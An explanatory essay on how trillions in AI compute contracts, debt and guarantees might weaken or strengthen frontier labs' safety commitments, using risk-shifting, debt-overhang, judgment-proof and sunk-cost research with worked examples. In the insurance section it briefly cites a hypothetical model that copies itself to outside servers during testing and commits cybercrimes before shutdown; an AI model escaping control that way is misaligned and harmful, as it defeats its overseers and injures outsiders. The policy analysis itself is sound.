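# How sunk capital in AI compute could affect safety commitments and regulation

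## What has been spent on AI compute, and who owes what

Training and running the most capable AI models takes vast numbers of specialized chips, whose capacity the industry calls compute. A few companies, known as frontier labs, train these models. Of these, Google builds many of its own data centers, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent capacity from hyperscalers or neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. A data center takes years to plan and build, so all these companies commit money well before they know what the capacity will earn. By late 2026 the commitments totaled trillions of dollars.

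People who worry about AI risk disagree about the effects of this spending. A lab with huge bills may cut corners on safety to pay them, or it may become more careful because it has so much to lose. A crash might make regulation more likely or less likely. Much depends on who has promised what to whom, including what the labs have promised their suppliers and the public.

A safety commitment is a lab's public promise about what it will or won't do before it trains or releases a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties extra precautions to what the company's models can do. One of its triggers is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which roughly means that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November 2026 that it might reach this point imminently, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term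 compute* (Rijo, 2026). A supplier can sue over an unpaid invoice, but outsiders have much less to enforce under the policy, which Anthropic writes and can rewrite.

### What counts as sunk

Talk of "sunk" money in AI tends to run together spending, debt, contracts and shareholders' investments, which put quite different pressures on a company.

A sunk cost is money already spent that the spender cannot recover. The electricity used in a finished training run is entirely sunk. Chips and buildings are only partly sunk, because their owner can sell them or rent them out, at least while the chips hold their value. Debt must be repaid on fixed dates, whatever happened to the borrowed money. A purchase obligation is a contract to pay for something in future, such as computing capacity. Under its strictest form, take-or-pay, the buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. Shareholders' money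 has no repayment date. If the company fails, shareholders lose what they invested but owe nothing more, which is known as limited liability.

In textbook economics, sunk costs should not affect a choice because they are the same for every option. Suppose a lab has spent $10 billion training a model. Its managers value releasing it now at $4 billion, and holding it back for six months of safety tests at $5 billion, because the tests may catch an expensive failure. Subtracting the $10 billion from both leaves losses of $6 billion and $5 billion. Waiting is still better by $1 billion, and the difference would be the same if the training had cost ten times as much. A manager who argues that the lab has spent too much to wait is committing the sunk cost fallacy.

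Suppose the same lab has $1 billion in the bank and owes a cloud company $3 billion at the end of those six months. An early release would bring in $2.5 billion by then, and waiting would bring in nothing. The lab owes the same amount whether it releases or waits, just as it had spent the same amount on training, but the debt changes the decision because the lab can pay only if it releases early. If it waits, it defaults, and the managers have to consider that they could lose the whole company. If the lab had $20 billion in the bank, it could pay either way, and the debt would no longer affect the decision. The size of a lab's obligations therefore matters less for safety than the chance that keeping a promise will leave the lab unable to meet them.

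### How much the cloud companies are spending

TrendForce, a market research firm, expects nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to spend a combined $957 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That is a rise of 106%, which implies about $465 billion in 2025. The firm forecasts more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, having raised its growth forecast for that year from 50% to 60%.

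The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings estimates that data-center and AI-related spending by Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX will total more than $7 trillion from 2025 through 2030, as reported in EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). S&P expects all six to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, meaning that their businesses will bring in less cash than they spend on new capacity, and it expects no recovery until 2029. Its forecast of a recovery assumes that revenue growth will speed up in 2028 while growth in capital spending slows.

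Companies that spend more cash than they take in have to raise the rest. Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, lists the ways S&P found they do this: borrowing, new shares, leases, joint ventures and special-purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to own one project and borrow against it. The hyperscalers also give residual value guarantees, promises to make up the difference if a building or a batch of chips is worth less than expected when a lease ends. Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said in October that a hyperscaler sometimes effectively guarantees a large data-center project or backs a smaller AI company, and that some of these promises may appear neither in company disclosures nor in the deals S&P rates. Any total for what the hyperscalers owe is therefore probably too low, and Habib had no estimate of how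 much extra debt these promises might represent.

### Who carries the risk

The hyperscalers have the most dollars at stake, but most of them also have large older businesses to fall back on. Oracle looks the most exposed to a single lab. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts about $300 billion in signed contracts for Oracle to supply AI computing power, all of it from OpenAI. Oracle said on November 20 that stock and bond sales that month, together with credit from its suppliers, had fully funded its side of the deal, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The funding allows Oracle to build the capacity, but bondholders, new shareholders and equipment makers now share the risk that OpenAI will not pay for it.

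Neoclouds have less money to absorb losses, and investors noticed in the autumn. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell 15 to 20% in one week of October, and yields on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%, which implies that investors saw a serious chance of default. Two other neoclouds, Firmus and Lambda, pulled or postponed their stock market listings. *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026) explains how Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, helps neoclouds keep buying from it. Lenders usually won't finance the full price of the chips, so Nvidia invests in the neocloud to help cover the rest. It also agrees to pay the landlord if the neocloud defaults on its lease, and to buy some of the neocloud's computing capacity.

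Nvidia's financing guarantees had reached $118 billion by November 2026, up from $108.5 billion a quarter earlier, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Up to $105 billion of this backs leases on one campus in Ohio, which the developer SB Energy is building for OpenAI. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Nvidia had at first considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion for the project. In exchange for Nvidia's guarantee, OpenAI promised to fill the campus with only Nvidia equipment.

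The $118 billion is the most Nvidia could owe. Nvidia pays only if a partner defaults, its exposure grows as construction proceeds, and it had paid nothing by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, said in November that the OpenAI guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way.

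Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 25, so two quarters' profit would more than cover the ceiling. Kress had argued in August that the risk was limited because Nvidia could move its chips to other customers and because the commitments would not all fall due at once. That is a good argument if one tenant fails, but a weaker one in a bust, when many tenants would fail together, other customers would have stopped buying, and Nvidia's profits would be falling. Nvidia also has to pay for the orders it has placed in advance with its suppliers. These supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

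All of these companies rely on lenders, and a third party often guarantees the debt. One financing vehicle bought Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom would owe most of the money and the lenders would lose the rest, minus whatever the chips sold for.

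### What Anthropic owes

Nearly every such chain ends with OpenAI or Anthropic. In mid-November 2026, AIStockWire counted $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing power. OpenAI was the buyer in $730.4 billion of them and Anthropic in $671.5 billion. These sums overlap with the hyperscalers' capital spending, so they should not be added to it. For example, Microsoft may build a data center whose cost OpenAI's payments are supposed to cover.

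Anthropic's obligations are the better documented of the two because it had to disclose them before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which began the process on October 26, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, but its contracts with suppliers contain no such requirement. An amendment of November 10 put its total purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

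AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including take-or-pay deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic can still leave these contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not repair it, and it can drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. It can also cancel part of a further $218 billion in contracts. The $900.9 billion includes an estimated $451.2 billion for leases that had not begun by September 30, some of which depend on the landlord getting financing or permits. A contract with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month is easier to leave. Under the terms disclosed in May, either side could end it on 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

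Anthropic's customers are less tightly bound by contract than Anthropic is. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that, to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It has begun offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum. By June these and similar contracts had locked in about $10.8 billion of future revenue, a little over 1% of what Anthropic has promised to pay out.

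In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that ordering too little capacity would send customers to competitors, while ordering too much could leave the company without the revenue to pay for it. He said that it plans around a pessimistic case, near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts. Ordering late is also expensive, because compute rented at short notice costs far more than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a $567 million loss in the third. It blamed the change mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, along with a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

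The $70.7 billion due within a year comes to about $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than monthly revenue in the third quarter. Rijo reported revenue of $16.96 billion for that quarter, or about $5.7 billion a month.

The comparison makes Anthropic look weaker than it is, for several reasons. Its third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than in the second quarter and more than twelve times that of the same quarter of 2025, and another rise of only 5% would close the gap. Anthropic also pays for much of this capacity only as suppliers deliver it, so if a data center is delayed, the payments are too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it when it filed in October, and notes that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. The November share sale was to raise up to $64.35 billion more, on the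 preliminary terms that EconoTimes reported (825 million shares at $70 to $78 each), though Anthropic would not receive the proceeds of any shares that existing holders sold.

Some of what the comparison omits makes Anthropic's position look weaker. Revenue has to cover salaries and every other cost as well as compute, and the compute bills will grow. If the $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030 includes the first year's $70.7 billion, as it appears to, the bills will average about $9.8 billion a month from October 2027 onward. At third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would fall about $4 billion short each month before paying for anything else. The company is in no danger of missing a payment in 2027, and a pause of a few months for safety reasons would not bankrupt it. The risk comes later in the decade, when its ability to pay will depend on growth that customers have mostly not promised.

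### What OpenAI owes

OpenAI has made no comparable public filing, so its obligations are harder to assess. The largest items in AIStockWire's count are the $300 billion Oracle contract and a $250 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud. No public document states whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of the $730.4 billion total. It can partly cancel the remaining $42.4 billion, which it owes to CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI may have far more freedom to cut its commitments than Anthropic has, or it may have almost none.

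The total keeps rising. News came on November 16, two days after that count, that OpenAI had agreed to take 457 megawatts of capacity for six years from TensorWave, a cloud company that uses chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, according to Dina (2026), *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. Earlier that month, OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to the headline of Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. That money is equity, which has no repayment date, and the amount is small compared with the contracts.

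OpenAI plans to spend more on compute than it has signed contracts for. In February 2026 it told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a July presentation put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion, but cautions that the two figures may not cover quite the same things. The July figures assumed that revenue would grow from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Over the same months, OpenAI lowered its forecast of the cash it would burn by 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Spending can rise while cash burn falls because partners finance much of the construction. This leaves much of the risk in OpenAI's plans with Oracle, SB Energy, Nvidia and their lenders.

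## The view that sunk capital weakens safety commitments

There are several arguments that heavy spending weakens safety, and people often conflate them. They depend on different conditions, and the evidence for some is much better than for others. Most began in the 1970s and 1980s as general theories about companies or human psychology.

### Payments that continue during a delay

Suppose a new model would earn $3 billion a month and use $2 billion a month of rented computing capacity. If the lab pays only for the capacity it uses, delaying the model by a month costs it $1 billion, because it loses the revenue but saves the rent. Under a take-or-pay contract, it owes the rent either way, so the same delay costs it $3 billion. The contract therefore triples the cost of waiting, even for a lab with no risk of bankruptcy.

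Before the lab signed, the $2 billion counted as a cost of releasing the model. Afterwards the lab owes the money whether it releases or pauses, so releasing looks better than it did. Managers who respond to this are not committing the sunk cost fallacy, because they are correct to leave out money the lab owes either way. A promise to pause for testing can therefore become much more expensive to keep after the lab has made it.

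The example assumes that the capacity sits idle during the delay. A lab could instead use it to serve older models, train new ones or run the safety tests, and it might be able to rent it to someone else. These uses are valuable when compute is scarce. In 2026, for example, spare capacity would have let Anthropic avoid some of its expensive short-notice rentals. The cost of waiting is closest to the full $3 billion in a glut, when nobody wants the capacity. It could exceed $3 billion if customers switch to a competitor during the delay and don't come back.

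### Gambling with lenders' money

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, argued that we don't see large companies with a single owner who has borrowed nearly all the money because nobody will lend $100 million to a firm whose owner has put in $10,000. Such an owner would make risky bets with large potential payoffs, keeping most of the gains if they succeeded and leaving most of the losses to the lenders if they failed. Economists call this risk-shifting, and Jensen and Meckling compared it to playing poker with borrowed money when one can lose only a small stake of one's own.

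The argument depends on limited liability. Since owners can't end up with less than zero, a wider spread of outcomes improves their best case without making their worst case worse. Jensen and Meckling imagined two projects with the same cost and market value, one with more variable results. An owner who chose before raising any money would not care which to pursue, but one who could borrow first would gain by promising lenders the steadier project and then switching to the riskier one.

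For example, a lab might be worth $60 billion if it delays a model for testing. If it releases the model now, it has a 90% chance of being worth $65 billion and a 10% chance of an accident that leaves it worthless. Releasing now is worth $58.5 billion on average, so owners with no debt would prefer to wait.

Now suppose the lab owes 50. If it waits, the owners keep 10 after repaying the lenders. If it releases, the owners have a 90% chance of keeping 15 and owe nothing after an accident. That is worth 13.5 to them on average, so they prefer to release. Compared with waiting, the owners gain 3.5 on average and the lenders lose 5, so together they are 1.5 worse off.

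| Debt | Owners, if the lab waits | Owners, if it releases (average) | Lenders, if the lab waits | Lenders, if it releases (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 58.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 45 | 45 | 15 | 13.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 31.5 | 30 | 27 |
| 50 | 10 | 13.5 | 50 | 45 |

Without debt, waiting is worth 1.5 more to the owners than releasing. For each unit of debt, they repay the full unit if the lab waits but only 0.9 on average if it releases, because they don't repay after an accident. Each unit therefore reduces the advantage of waiting by 0.1, and once debt passes 15, the owners do better if the lab releases.

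In the same example, the largest accident risk the owners would accept is 5 (the extra value of a successful early release) divided by 65 minus the debt. With no debt, they would release only if the risk were below 7.7%. With a debt of 50, they would accept a risk of up to 33%. As the debt approaches 60, they would accept almost any risk, because waiting would leave them with almost nothing. A moderate debt therefore changes only close decisions, but a debt near the value of the firm can lead the owners to release when the risk is clearly too high.

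Lenders know this and can charge more interest, attach conditions to the loan or refuse to lend. Jensen and Meckling themselves describe the bondholders in their example as naive. But some lenders to AI projects have less reason than usual to watch the borrower. Broadcom's guarantee, for instance, covers most of the debt behind one batch of Anthropic's leased chips. This gives Broadcom a reason to care about Anthropic's risks, but Broadcom also sells chips to the industry and profits when labs grow quickly.

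The example also leaves out some things that would make owners more careful. A lab with larger future profits to lose (its franchise value) could carry more debt before the choice changed. In the example, managers also want only to enrich shareholders, which is probably too cynical a view of some labs.

### Harm to people outside the company

So far, only the owners and lenders lose anything in an accident. Suppose an accident also does 100 worth of harm to outsiders. Counting everyone, the average value of releasing then falls from 58.5 to 48.5, and waiting is better by 11.5 instead of 1.5. The owners' calculation doesn't change, because an accident leaves the lab worthless and a court would have nothing to collect.

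Even without debt, a lab's owners can make the wrong choice in this example. If a successful release were worth 68 instead of 65, they would release, since releasing would be worth 61.2 to them and not releasing would be worth 60. With the harm included, releasing would be worth only 51.2.

Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it cannot fully pay the damages it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability as if it cost $30,000. They may therefore take up dangerous activities that they should avoid, and take too little care while doing them. For example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

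In his model, a company takes care at a cost of *x*. More care lowers *p(x)*, the probability of an accident that does harm *L*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*. A risk-neutral company whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* will instead minimize *x + p(x)y*, because it can't lose more than its assets.

For example, a test might cost 2 and cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. If the accident would do 100 of harm, the test prevents 5 of harm on average, so it is worth running. A company with assets of 100 will run it, but a company with assets of 30 won't, because it can lose at most 30 and the test therefore saves it only 1.5 on average.

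That result assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it failed to take proper care. If the law treats the test as proper care, the company with assets of 30 can avoid liability by spending 2 on the test. Skipping it would cost the company 3 on average, so it runs the test. A company with assets of 15 would still skip the test. A negligence rule therefore gives a lab a much stronger reason to test, but only if courts can say what proper testing of a frontier model is, which they have had few chances to do.

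*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this reasoning to frontier labs and proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes as a remedy. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a professional interest in this proposal, though his employer did not fund the research. He argues that the judgment-proof problem affects companies with considerable assets only when the accident is very large. He also expects liability and insurance to matter most when the victims aren't customers, because customers can punish a careless company by leaving. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

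Even a lab as valuable as OpenAI might be unable to pay for a bad enough accident if its value rests mainly on future profits, because the accident could wipe out those profits just as the victims made their claims.

 Victims might then also have to queue behind lenders with claims on particular assets, such as the lab's chips.

Trout credits the economist T. Randolph Beard with a complication to this theory. A company that expects to lose everything to its victims may find safety spending cheap, because some of that money would otherwise go to the victims. Shavell answers that this effect matters less as accidents become less likely, so it offers little comfort about rare catastrophes. Trout also finds problems in the AI industry that are unrelated to labs' finances, including overconfident founders and a race for market share.

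### Safety spending that mostly benefits lenders

Debt can also discourage owners from spending on safeguards. Myers (1976) described the general problem, now known as debt overhang, in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*. He considered a firm whose only asset is the chance to make one investment. If the firm owes money that falls due after the decision, its owners will invest only if the project is worth more than its cost and the debt combined. Suppose the project costs 10 and would be worth 55, and the firm owes 50. Investing would create 45 of value, but the owners would put in 10 and get back only 5, so they don't invest.

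In the release example, suppose the lab could remove the 10% accident risk by spending 4 on safeguards, without delaying the release. That would raise the lab's average value by 6.5, so owners with no debt would pay for the safeguards. If the lab owes 50, the lenders receive 5 of the benefit, because they no longer risk losing their money, and the owners receive only 1.5, which is less than the 4 they would spend.

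Myers counted maintenance, research, and the recruitment and training of staff, as well as large new projects, as investments that owners can decline to make. Spending on a lab's safety team fits that description well. He also thought that loan contracts could rarely solve the problem. A lender could require the firm to make every worthwhile investment, but to enforce this it would have to prove in court that a particular investment was worthwhile, using estimates from the firm's own managers. It would probably be even harder to prove that a lab had skipped a worthwhile safety test.

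The lenders in the example would gain 5 from safeguards that cost 4, so they could offer to pay for them. Such a deal is easier to reach with one large creditor or guarantor who understands the technology than with thousands of bondholders who don't. Myers also found that the distortion disappears if the debt falls due before the investment decision, because lenders can then take over a firm that fails to pay and make the investment themselves. But many compute contracts run for years, well past any particular release.

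### When a compute contract acts like debt

Risk-shifting and debt overhang can arise only if a creditor would lose money if the lab failed. A take-or-pay contract makes waiting more expensive even if the lab is certain to meet its obligation. The judgment-proof problem can arise without such a creditor or obligation, as long as an accident could do more harm than the lab could pay for.

This matters because most of the labs' payment commitments are for future computing capacity. A company that owes a bank 50 has already received the money, whereas a lab that has agreed to pay 50 for capacity will get the capacity in return, and may be able to resell it or return it to a supplier who can resell it.

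Suppose the lab in the release example owes 50 under a compute contract instead of a loan, and the supplier could resell the capacity for 40. If the lab failed, the supplier would lose 10, so the contract affects the owners' choice in the same way as a loan of 10. That is below the threshold of 15, so they wait. If the price of compute then falls and the supplier could resell the capacity for only 30, it would lose 20 if the lab failed, and the owners would prefer to release the model even though it is just as dangerous as before.

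The large sums committed in compute contracts are therefore a poor measure of how strongly a lab's owners are tempted to gamble. Short-notice compute was so expensive in late 2026 that many of these contracts were probably worth more than the labs had agreed to pay. They would become a burden if prices fell, so on this argument the danger is greater after a crash in compute prices than during the boom before it.

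### Reluctance to abandon past spending

Managers may also press on because they have already spent so much. Psychologists call this the sunk cost effect. A closely related idea, escalation of commitment, is that people put more into a failing course of action when they chose it themselves.

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports the best-known experiments. In one, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Neither trip could be refunded, yet 33 of 61 students chose the $100 trip. In another, students played the president of an airline deciding whether to fund a plane that radar couldn't detect, after a rival had launched a better one. When the company had already spent $9 million of a $10 million budget, 41 of 48 students would spend the last $1 million, but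 only 10 of 60 would spend $1 million on the project when the company had spent nothing.

Arkes and Blumer then asked a new group to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those who had read about the earlier spending put it at 41% on average, compared with 34% among those who had not. If people make the same mistake about safety, a lab's managers could believe that an expensive model is safer than it is. The experiment measured beliefs about profit, though, so applying its result to safety is an extrapolation.

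The test with real money gave weaker evidence. Arkes and Blumer sold theater season tickets for $15 or at a randomly assigned discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for those with discounts. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the difference disappeared in the second half. In *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski call the sunk cost effect "empirically elusive" and argue that assigning discounts may not be a good way to produce it.

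The evidence for escalation of commitment is even less reliable. In Barry Staw's original 1976 study, people played a financial executive who gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions. They then learned how both had done over five years and split another $20 million between the two divisions. In a second version, somebody else had made the first choice. Staw found that people gave far more to a failing division when they had picked it themselves.

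In a 2021 study in Economics and Business Review, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated the task with 365 people and found no such effect. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. Unlike Staw, however, they did not ask the people who made the first choice to justify it in writing. That difference may matter here because executives at AI labs have justified their spending plans to investors many times.

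Other replication attempts have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists the Polish failure and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw.

The evidence for the broader sunk cost effect is somewhat better. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell had people work to earn a lottery and then offered to swap it for one that was plainly better. Most took the swap, but 23% kept the lottery they had earned. About a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own. None of these studies tested executives deciding whether to release a dangerous product.

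McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, object to calling this behavior a fallacy, arguing that it is often rational because past spending carries information, affects one's reputation or leaves less money and time for alternatives. A lab that has spent most of its budget on one model may be unable to afford a safer replacement. Its managers may also reasonably think they had good reasons for starting the project, even if they no longer remember them all. *Mnemonomics* (2011) develops a similar theory, in which limited memory helps explain the sunk-cost bias.

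The reputational reason has some experimental support. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who continued after an earlier investment as more competent and confident than people who stopped. When there had been no earlier investment, the ratings were reversed. An executive who cancels an expensive model may therefore seem less competent and confident, even if the decision is sensible.

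This reply implies that the managers are acting rationally, but that offers little reassurance about safety. Training could perhaps correct a mistake, but it would not help if managers were right that investors would think less of them for stopping, or if the lab really had no money left for an alternative.

Companies can also use past spending to influence other people. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building new plants before opponents noticed. By the time opponents challenged the license, he said, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody sensible would stop the project. He expected regulators and the public to treat the money already spent as a reason to finish, whether or not the industry did. An AI company could try the same with data centers.

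The psychology may also not carry over neatly to safety decisions. In *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020) found that past spending influenced people less when continuing would hurt somebody else. Their participants read about the harm in a description, but managers at a lab usually face a disputed chance of harm, which is much easier to explain away when billions of dollars depend on the answer.

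## The view that invested capital makes labs careful, or changes little

One argument is that heavy investment should make a lab careful, because the more the lab is worth, the more its owners could lose in an accident. Studies of banks offer some support for this. Others who worry about AI think the amount invested matters little, because labs cut corners when they fear losing to a rival, however much they have spent.

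### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest when buyers can't judge quality before they pay and no court will enforce the promise. They assumed that customers talk to each other, so a seller who cheats one of them loses them all. But this threat isn't enough in a perfectly competitive market, where the price only just covers the cost of good work, so a seller has no extra profit to lose by cheating. Sellers therefore have a financial reason to stay honest only if the profits from future sales are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

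Suppose a company earns $100 million a year more than it needs to stay in business. At an interest rate of 5%, that income is worth $2 billion today, so the company would not cheat for a gain of $1 billion. At 15%, the same income is worth about $670 million, so the company would cheat for that gain.

Profits like these attract newcomers. Buyers distrust anyone who charges less, so the newcomers compete by sinking money into things that would lose their value if the company lost its good name, such as advertising or a luxurious storefront. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral, which a company forfeits if it cheats. Assets used in production can serve the same purpose. A company that buys a machine it can't easily resell has more to lose than one that rents by the month, and Klein and Leffler say the same of long-term supply contracts that are hard to escape. By their logic,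 a lab's compute contracts ought to reassure its customers.

The view that invested capital makes labs careful is compatible with the rule that sunk costs should not affect decisions. A seller behaves well to protect future income, and past spending matters only because it helps to produce that income. If a lab spent $10 billion on a model nobody wants, the spending gives it no reason to be careful, because the model has no future income to protect.

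Collateral also restrains only the people who would lose it. If an accident ruined a lab, its shareholders would lose the future income from their investment, but limited liability would protect them from having to pay the lab's outstanding compute bills. Compute that a lab has promised to buy therefore gives shareholders much less reason to be careful than compute they have already paid for.

Customers also have to find out about the cheating, which is harder with AI safety than with most products. A skipped test will usually go unnoticed, because most of the time nothing goes wrong. If customers discovered one skipped test in ten, the company with $2 billion to lose would expect to lose only $200 million by skipping one, so a gain of $1 billion would tempt it.

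Finally, the company must expect to keep making sales. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows when a company will make its last sale, no price is high enough to keep it honest. It will cheat in the last period, so buyers won't pay for quality then. That leaves the company with nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The arrangement can survive if nobody knows when the last sale will be. A lab close to bankruptcy is in a similar position to a company nearing a known last sale. So is a lab whose managers think the first company to build a sufficiently powerful AI will win permanently, since they would not expect to need their customers' trust afterward.

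### Future profits in the release example

Franchise value, the future profit that a company would lose if it failed, can reverse the effect of debt. In the earlier release example, owners who owed 50 preferred an early release, worth 13.5 on average, to waiting, worth 10. If the lab also has future profits worth *F*, which an accident would destroy, waiting is worth 10 + *F* and releasing is worth 0.9 × (15 + *F*), or 13.5 + 0.9*F*, on average. The owners then prefer waiting once *F* exceeds 35. For any debt up to 60, they prefer waiting when *F* exceeds the debt minus 15, so each unit of future profit offsets one unit of debt.

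Future profits also give a lab more reason to avoid harming outsiders. In the example based on Shavell's model, a company with assets of 30 skipped a test that cost 2 and cut the risk of an accident from 10% to 5%. If it also had future profits of 20 at stake, the test would save it 2.5 on average, so it would run the test. But even if an accident would do 10,000 of harm, the company would take only as much care as if the harm were 50, the most it could lose.

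All of this assumes the lab survives a delay. If it owes 62 but would have only 60 after waiting, and nobody will lend against its future profits, then waiting bankrupts it and its owners are certain to lose those profits.

| Debt | Future profits | Owners, if the lab waits | Owners, if it releases (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 13.5 |
| 50 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 50 | 60 | 70 | 67.5 |
| 62 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
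| 62 | 35 | 0 | 34.2 |
| 62 | 60 | 0 | 56.7 |

Future profits of 60 are enough to make the owners wait if the debt is 50, but with a debt of 62 they would release even if an accident were more likely than not.

The lenders would prefer the lab to wait, because they would recover 60 if it did and 55.8 on average if it released. They should therefore be willing to forgive 2 of the debt, which would be enough to make owners with future profits of 60 wait. As with paying for safeguards, a lab with many creditors would find such a deal harder to reach, since each creditor would want the others to make the concession.

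### Evidence from banks

Economists have tested these ideas mostly on banks. The US government insured deposits for a fee that did not depend on how risky a bank was, so depositors had little reason to watch what a bank did with their money. This system worked well for most of fifty years, then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that the trouble came because growing competition had made a bank's charter, its license to operate, less valuable. Banks with less to lose made riskier investments and held less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

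In a working paper, Keeley (1988) tested this with data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He measured charter value by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their book value, and found that banks with less valuable charters took more risk. Similarly, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, found that banks with high franchise value held more capital and had safer portfolios from 1986 to 1994.

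Other studies had less clear results. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, lists two whose results depended on the years they covered, and another in which the choices of well-capitalized banks did not fit the theory. This is partly because of how Keeley's ratio works. A bank's market value includes the value of its government guarantee, which is worth more to a riskier bank, so a high ratio can mean either good prospects or a valuable guarantee. Jones, Miller and Yeager (2011), in *Charter value, Tobin's Q and bank risk during the subprime financial crisis*, add that the ratio rose sharply in the 1990s as deregulation continued, although the theory implied that it should fall. They think it is still somewhat useful for ranking banks.

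Gan's own test avoids some of these problems by using a shock from outside the industry. In 1986 oil prices collapsed and a new federal law removed tax breaks for real estate. House prices in Houston fell by more than 30% between 1984 and 1987, and Texas savings banks stopped making money on their existing loans. Those with high franchise value tended to reduce their risks, while those with low franchise value tended to gamble. If AI labs behaved similarly, a crash would make some more careful and others more reckless, depending on whether they still had good prospects.

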